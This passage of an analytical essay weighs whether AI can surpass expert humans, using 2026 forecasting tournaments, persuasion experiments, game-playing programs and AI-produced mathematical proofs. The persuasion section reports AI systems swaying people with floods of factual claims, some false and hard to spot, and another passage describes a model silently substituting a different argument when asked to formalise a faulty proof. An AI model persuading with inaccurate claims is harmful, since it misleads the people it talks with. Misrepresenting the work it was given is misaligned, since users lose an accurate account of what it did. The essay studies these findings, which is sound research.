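The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error, which is zero if q equals p. The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, which remains however good the forecaster is. If the true chance is 0.7, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse. If professionals' remaining errors are about this size, even an ideal machine would barely beat them. This is the strongest argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

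This argument is weak because p depends on what the forecaster knows. A "true chance of 0.7" means that the event happens in 7 out of 10 situations that look the same to this forecaster. Suppose someone who also reads the local newspapers can divide those situations into two equal groups, with chances of 0.9 and 0.5. Her best expected scores are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. She beats the supposedly best possible score of 0.21 by 0.04, four times what the other forecaster lost by being ten points off.

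Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, but it makes "near the limit" ambiguous. If the limit depends on what a trained team can read in the time it has, it doesn't apply to a system that reads more. If it depends on all publicly available information, nobody has shown that people are close to it.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* gives examples of what reading more can involve. The startup Preseen's AI agent answered one question by interpreting Amharic election results from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board, and another by watching Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The writer, a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. This is an advantage in performance, but a person with enough time and enough languages could do the same work.

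Professionals' probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, but calibration is much too weak a test of whether they are near the limit. In a 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, about 33 percent of the yes-or-no questions had the answer yes. Someone who said 33 percent every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the subjects, and would have scored about 0.22.

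### Ten professionals against ten bots

That tournament was part of FutureEval, a series in which Metaculus compares AI systems with its best human forecasters. It is the closest thing to a direct test of the forecasting prediction. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the results for spring 2026. Between January and April, 173 bots answered questions on politics, economics, technology, sport and other subjects. A team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on Metaculus, answered 99 of the same questions.

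Metaculus compared the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. It picked the bots by their results on the other questions, so that good luck on the 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was its members' median forecast. The bots' head-to-head score on a question was 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

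The bots' average score was −1.25. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the correct answer a 49.4 percent chance when the professionals gave it 50 percent. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03, which is like giving the correct answer a 41 percent chance.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
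| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −7 to 6, calculated from the reported p-value |

The spring interval includes zero, so the professionals may not have been better at all. A sample of 99 questions is also too small to detect a small difference reliably. Half the width of the interval is 3.62 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.82 points and a standard deviation of about 18.2 points across questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 2-point difference with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, Metaculus would need ((1.645 + 0.842) × 18.2 / 2)² questions, or a little over 500. With 99 questions, the chance is only about 30 percent. Collecting 500 at the spring rate would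 take five seasons, and the bots would have changed by then.

The result rules out a large AI lead in spring 2026, since the top of the interval is only 2.37 points. The test therefore did not refute the prediction. But we would expect parity both if AI had reached a ceiling and if it was still improving and just passing the human level.

The two teams worked under different conditions. The professionals had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half before the question closed and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The extra time helped the professionals with research, but the bots may have had fresher news than any professional who didn't revise at the end. The professionals would presumably have done worse with only an hour and a half. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim sets no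 time limit, so letting people work at their own pace is a reasonable way to test it.

The professionals had a clearer lead as individuals. Nine of the ten scored higher than every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. This lead had shrunk by the next season (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). Only four of the ten professionals beat every bot that season, and the bot team trailed by only 0.26 points. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best few systems have reached parity with professionals.

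Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better language models, and some from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, most of which run a search and then give a model the same standard prompt several times. At least one of them had reached the top ten in each earlier tournament, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th. The winning bot gathered news from several services in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would decide each question, and combined several forecasts.

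### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cups

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the others from databases of things such as armed conflicts and share prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model.

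By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had changed its assessment, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. "Parity" here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable, which is a weaker claim than saying they are equal.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had taken part only once, in 2024. The institute compares them with newer AI systems using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to complain, but the problem is real. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people with whatever simple tools they have at the time, and superforecasters may be better in 2026 than they were in 2024, partly because they can use AI for research.

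On market questions, ForecastBench also shows each forecaster the current market price. In a forum post, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 had done worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. An AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest to beating it. Their similar scores on these questions are weak evidence of similar skill, because anyone can score well by repeating the price. Their failure to beat it could mean that markets were already near the irreducible error, or that there were too few questions to detect a small advantage.

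The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots answer about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026 two people finished ahead of Preseen's AI, and Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 5 September an AI won the summer Cup, the first time one had taken first place, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top places. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

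This was a milestone, but it is worse evidence about the prediction than FutureEval. With hundreds of entrants and about fifty questions, luck has a large effect on who comes first. Hindustan Times also cautions that the entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and that the questions cover only a few months. The entrants also compete as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches.

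AI forecasters have made money too. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A program could do this without better judgement than the best humans, because it can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need several hours to find one and several more to work out what to bet. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken the easy money. Newspapers also seldom report on traders who lose their stakes, so the public hears mostly about the wins.

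### How much room forecasting has left

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks AI will level off near the best humans. His study found that markets predicted sports results and cinema takings only 3 to 6 percent more accurately than simple statistical models, which used little more than facts such as each team's record or the number of screens showing a film. Since the combined judgement of many people with money at stake added so little, perhaps little more can be known about these outcomes in advance.

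Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a misleading example because its organisers work to make it unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a game whose result they knew. In Reeves's sports data, the markets improved on a constant 50 percent forecast by about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improve on it by about 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

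Since a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, the professionals' 0.13 improvement leaves them with about 0.12, which is the most that any forecaster could still gain on those questions. Part of that is irreducible error and part is the professionals' own mistakes and missing information, and nobody knows the proportions. Alexander estimates the ceiling by assuming that AI will improve on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it. This puts the ceiling well above today's professionals, but Reeves doubts that another advance of that size is possible. Alexander says his post isn't a decisive refutation, and he puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 percent.

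Differences between people are better evidence that forecasters can be further from the limit than they seem. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters did looking 60 days ahead. Someone who measured only the ordinary forecasters might have concluded that events 300 days away were mostly chance. This is a reason not to assume that the best group so far is the best possible, though it doesn't show that a similar improvement on the superforecasters is possible.

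How far a forecaster can surpass humans also depends on the question. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and reading more won't help much. By contrast, Alexander suggests that a mind that really understood AI and economics could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too strong, because the answer also depends on elections, wars and laws over more than two decades. But understanding would surely help more with that question than with predicting rain three weeks from now.

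AI may have caught up with human forecasters only on the kinds of question usually used in tournaments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, distinguishes these from conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told Alexander they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Governments and companies often need answers to such questions so they can compare the likely effects of different policies.

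If the best bots stay level with the professionals for several more seasons while the underlying models keep improving at other work, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look much stronger. The small change between spring and summer 2026 might be the start of such a plateau, or it might be noise, since the margins of error are wide enough that the bots' true improvement could have been 7 points. A lead of several points over a team of professionals, repeated over a few hundred questions, would refute their prediction.

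An AI that only matches professional forecasters can still replace most of their labour, because its forecasts are so much cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Persuading people by text

People's resistance limits persuasion as irreducible error limits forecasting, because some people won't change their minds whatever anyone says. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, trained persuaders already do nearly as well as anyone could, at least when their listeners stand to lose by agreeing.

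*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows each human group's effect relative to the control group, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

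| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers with no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, who saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better in major international contests, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
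| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the ten issues themselves. The best could win £1,000, and each earned a bonus for every conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for every human persuader, and none was higher than the AI's average.

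These results are strong evidence that expert humans are far from the limit of how much a text conversation can change political opinions. The AI systems that beat these experts, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the most capable available.

The AI's advantage came largely from how fast it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, whereas the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

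The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. An AI that overwhelms people with facts, some of them wrong, is more persuasive by this experiment's measure, though few people would say it argues better.

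Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for tasks where speed matters, such as reactor control. But they also said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and they named persuasion as one where AI wouldn't pull ahead. They could argue that the exception includes a 14-minute chat about public policy, but it would then apply to much more of ordinary life than their reactor example suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor could better defend their view by pointing to the tools that the human persuaders lacked. The chat software blocked everyone from pasting text, to keep out AI-written messages, and it didn't let the persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might have closed much of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor allow their trained humans this sort of "simple automated tool" in forecasting, but this study didn't test it.

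The AI's lead was also much smaller when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. The importance of such a lead outside an experiment would depend on how often people have these conversations. The results might not apply to speech, or to persuaders people already know and trust.

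### Acting against one's own interest

People give up nothing by changing their opinion of a policy, so the first three experiments don't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. The fourth comes closer because it involved money. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

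Someone who gives away 21 pence is 21 pence poorer, and in that narrow sense has acted against their own interest. But people often give to charity because they want to help, and a participant who learns what a small donation can do for a child may be doing what they would want on reflection. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection in their 2025 essay, about an earlier test in which an AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often do this voluntarily, so they aren't changing their standard in response to the later result when they say that a £1 donation doesn't count.

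The experiment does weaken their reason for the prediction. They expected AI to gain little because people were already near the limit, yet in text conversations AI raised about three times as much from donors as professional fundraisers did. To keep the prediction, they need to explain why the limit would be so much lower when the person has something serious to lose. One plausible explanation is that people become more suspicious and check what they hear when the stakes are high. In that case, most of the 37 claims might not help an AI persuade them, and some of the false ones would make it less persuasive.

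People worry most about cases such as someone talking an employee into revealing a password or a pensioner into sending savings to a fraudster. Researchers can't ethically run those for real, but they could come closer than a donation experiment does by offering participants a choice of two payments and having the persuader argue for the smaller one, with nobody else receiving the difference. Human con artists would be the right comparison group, and they would probably want more than the £140 an hour the canvassers got.

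## Machine results that no human had reached

Forecasting and persuasion contests compare AI with people who are doing the same job. In games, science and mathematics, a machine can also produce something new to everyone. Being first means little by itself, since a program that multiplies two random 50-digit numbers has almost certainly found a product nobody had written down. What matters is why people hadn't got there, and the possible reasons fall into four grades:

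- *Unreached*: nobody had done it, but people could have with a realistic amount of effort.
- *Impractical*: people know how to do it, but it would take them far too long.
- *Check-only*: people can confirm the result once they have it, but they could not have found it.
- *Uncheckable*: people can neither find the result nor confirm it.

"People" here means the experts in a field, working without AI for a few decades. The standard is what they could do in practice, because in principle a patient clerk could run any of the programs by hand. The hardest grade to establish is check-only, where people can check a result but couldn't have found it. Decades of failure suggest that they couldn't, but somebody might have found it the following year.

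### Go and chess

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned Go and chess without any. AlphaZero's neural network looked at a position, gave each legal move a probability and estimated who would win. A search through possible continuations then usually found a better move than the network's first guess. As the program played itself, training adjusted the network to bring its guesses closer to the moves the search had picked and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. In a 1,000-game chess match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero beat a version of the chess program Stockfish from that time in 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

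AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second. A person who looked at one position a second would need nearly 17 hours to examine as many. Matching its overall strength is therefore impractical for people, though they may find its individual ideas easier to reach.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero. They searched its internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern as a new concept only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did, and if a weaker version of the network could learn it from example positions. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and attempted new positions of the same kind. All four improved, although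 with so few players, practice alone might explain some of the improvement. The result still suggests that people can learn part of what AlphaZero knew and they had not yet discovered.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), scored more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human play rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years. The scoring favours players who copy a program, so memorised openings probably account for part of the rise. Even so, people had played Go for thousands of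 years without finding some of these moves, and professionals adopted them within a few years of seeing them.

The same programs have a weakness that a beginner can understand. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general. It let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounded the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. Researchers later tried three kinds of defence, and newly trained attacking programs beat all of them.

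KataGo is therefore superhuman on average against opponents who play normally, but worse than an amateur in certain positions. It can beat strong professionals, but it is not safe against an opponent who has studied it. The attack is also a result that no human had reached, since people had played against these programs for years without noticing the weakness that another machine found.

### Proteins and an enzyme

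A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, lists the traditional ways of finding that shape, such as firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, and notes how much labour they take. Finding one structure can take a laboratory months or years.

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest, entrants had to predict protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next best entrant's was nearly 3. DeepMind and its partners later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. If a laboratory could determine one structure a month, 10,000 laboratories would need almost 1,700 years to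 determine that many.

Finding all the shapes in the collection by experiment is therefore impractical for people, though they could find any one of them that way. Predicting shapes by calculation is a different task, and biologists had worked on it for about half a century without coming close to AlphaFold's accuracy. On that task AlphaFold is a reasonable candidate for check-only, since experimenters can test any prediction they care about. They need to test the important ones because the predictions vary in reliability. AlphaFold also relies heavily on past human work, because it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment.

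A more recent claim in biology is harder to assess. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because "helped discover" doesn't specify how much of the work Claude did. But if the group is right, the case doesn't show what Claude would have found without its findings. Testing that would require giving Claude only what was public before the group shared anything. At most, no human had yet made the discovery, and the people closest to it may have been about to.

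### The Navier–Stokes proof

In mathematics, people can confirm a result without repeating years of laboratory work. They can write the proof in Lean, a programming language with a small program called the kernel that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. The kernel checks the proof only against the statement as typed, so people still have to make sure that this statement is the one they care about.

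The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth. The alternative is a "blow-up", in which the equations make the fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had proved that a fluid at rest can blow up when acted on by a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows.

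About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They produced roughly 130 billion words and word fragments. Reading them full time at 250 words a minute would take over 3,000 years. Another model then took 17 hours to produce the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million.

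No human team could have done this in 88 hours, but people were already close to the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who didn't use AI. They built a flow from an infinite series of layers and showed that the layers blow up together, though each behaves well alone. But the forces on the layers didn't combine into the smooth force that the prize problem requires. The agents overcame that last obstacle. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. The proof therefore belongs in the unreached grade.

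Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted results on closely related equations. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI's staff or agents had learned of their approach. OpenAI denies that either saw the work before it was public. It first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Later, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, it said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Outsiders can't check this finding, which affects how much of the last step can be credited to the agents alone.

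The Lean version compiles, and the mathematicians NPR contacted believed the theorem, but they had much more trouble with the 166-page paper that was supposed to explain it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that that paper and the code don't contain the same argument. For example, the 166-page paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five.

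They also gave a simple example of how such a mismatch arises. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, but this did not verify the argument they had supplied.

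Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. Either way, mathematicians can trust the theorem but not the paper, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to learn the method and use it elsewhere.

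### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The company says its own audit found the error, while some news reports credit outside experts.

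By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he ran every Lean proof in the release and found them internally consistent, though he didn't understand any of them. His check rules out logical gaps in those proofs but doesn't show that each one proves what its manuscript claims.

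The remaining results depend on human readers to check them, and those readers had covered very little of the material. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious.

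Probably no human had reached most of these results before, in some cases because nobody had tried. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. An average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, little enough that the model could try a great many problems and keep the ones that worked.

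It did try thousands, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Without them, nobody can tell whether the model solves half of the problems at this level or one in fifty. Testing every model on the same list of problems helps. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, for example, has 68 open problems and is named after the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of them. Even with a fixed list, the number of problems one model solves within a set budget is different from the total solved across all attempts. That total can only rise as people run more models and spend more money, so it is a poor guide to any one system's reliability.

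### Proofs too long to read

Long before language models existed, computers were producing proofs that nobody could read. According to the four-colour theorem, any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring countries share one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then took over 1,000 hours to show that none of these could appear in a smallest map that needed five colours, so no such map exists.

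The proof about Pythagorean triples is far longer. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that one can colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red and blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, and their program ruled them all out by eliminating huge groups at once. The full proof took up 200 terabytes, which would take about six million years to read at one character a second.

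In principle, people could have produced both proofs, not just checked them. The mathematicians devised the strategy and knew why a long enough list of cases would settle the question, and the computer did the work that would have taken them too long. The fact that people cannot read a proof is therefore not evidence that a machine has had an idea.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of a certain function, and implies that the number of primes strays as little as possible from a formula that estimates it. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, and released 17 million lines of Lean code.

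*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how experts confirmed the result within a day without reading the code. Number theorists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two whose own reliability had been formally proved. An error would have to get past all of these, which is much less likely than two or three tired referees making a mistake.

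Much of the proof's length turned out to be unnecessary. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted that he had been joking when he said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days after his announcement, colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, which at 50 lines a page cuts the code from 340,000 pages to about 1,500. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version with several tools and found no errors. He has also been writing an account of the ideas for human readers, which was 265 pages long and still incomplete in late November.

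Claude seems to have supplied ideas, unlike the computer used in the four-colour proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length a note in which Alpöge says that he chose a simpler problem to imitate and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude proposed the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that Alpöge was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned his own summary of them might make no sense.

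This is the best candidate for check-only in mathematics, because generations of the best number theorists had tried and failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi also quotes, argues that the result can't be explained by AI solving whichever famous problems happen to be easy for it, since people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. That answers the worry about selection well, but it doesn't show that people couldn't have found the proof. Alpöge expects the proof to become far simpler, and if the textbook version rests on two or three ideas that any number theorist can follow, many will think that someone would have found them anyway. Nobody will be able to test that, because mathematicians now know that a proof exists and roughly where to look.

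### How far the checking had got

OpenAI's other large claim of the autumn concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory makes mathematical sense ("existence") and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model addressed only existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November. They had confirmed that the Lean code matched the problem, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. The result therefore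 belongs in the unreached grade, since people could probably have proved it but had not.

The table shows where the main mathematical claims stood at the end of November 2026.

| Claim | What software had checked | What was missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | The theorem, in Lean | A reliable written proof; Clay's review | Unreached |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Not the whole argument | A file of numerical data that a key step needs | Too early to say |
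| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | About 42 percent of the main results | Expert reading of nearly everything else | Mostly unreached |
| Yang–Mills existence | The theorem, in about a million lines of Lean | The written proof, which OpenAI had not released | Unreached |
| Riemann hypothesis | The theorem, with several independent checkers | A complete explanation for human readers | Possibly check-only |

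Clay had not awarded a prize for any of these. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. On 11 September it said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review.

All of these results can be checked, but this is weak evidence about what machines can do, because people list a result as an achievement only after somebody has confirmed it. An uncheckable result would look like the manuscripts that have no Lean proof and that no specialist can follow, and nobody would know whether it was a discovery or a mistake. Such results are more likely outside mathematics, where no proof checker can confirm that a 30-year economic plan or a theory of consciousness is right.

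Some philosophers would say that the Riemann proof hasn't passed the test either. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI "proofs" do neither. They are right that something valuable is missing, but someone whose own theorem assumes the Riemann hypothesis can now rely on that assumption, whether or not the code that established it is called a proof. Referees used to be able to confirm that a statement was true only by understanding why it was true. So far, the machine has done much better at confirming that statements are true than at showing why.

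### Tool or discoverer

In most of these cases, people chose the problems, built the systems and judged the results, as someone who holds the tool view can point out. The same is true of much human research. A supervisor may teach a doctoral student in mathematics the methods of her field and give her a problem, and examiners decide whether she has solved it. Mathematicians still credit her with the proof, because she found the argument.

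By that standard, credit for the four-colour theorem goes to Appel and Haken. In the Riemann case, if Alpöge's account is accurate, he and Claude share the credit, and Claude's share is large. For many of the manuscripts, no one has named a person who supplied an idea, and if the model also chose some of the questions, people did not even pick those problems.

The Navier–Stokes proof is less clear because OpenAI's staff did more than state the problem. They gave groups of agents different versions of it. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved other agents onto Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A good research director does similar work, though a program could probably do much of it. Nobody has reported what the agents would have achieved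 with only the official problem statement, so we don't know how much difference the staff made. Measuring that now would require a model that had never seen the solution, and several million dollars for each attempt.

The view of AI as a tool is more convincing about what happens after the proof. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that the Navier–Stokes problem had mattered for the human understanding behind the answer, and that mathematicians had so far extracted very little. Terence Tao of UCLA argues, in a lecture McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof to replace the first one. If the task is to improve what mathematicians understand, nearly all of the work remains after a 17-million-line file has been produced.

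AI systems also help people digest proofs. Rubinstein is writing his account of the Riemann proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems, and Claude shortened the code. People have to understand the proof themselves, but their understanding does not affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

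## What performance "across tasks" means

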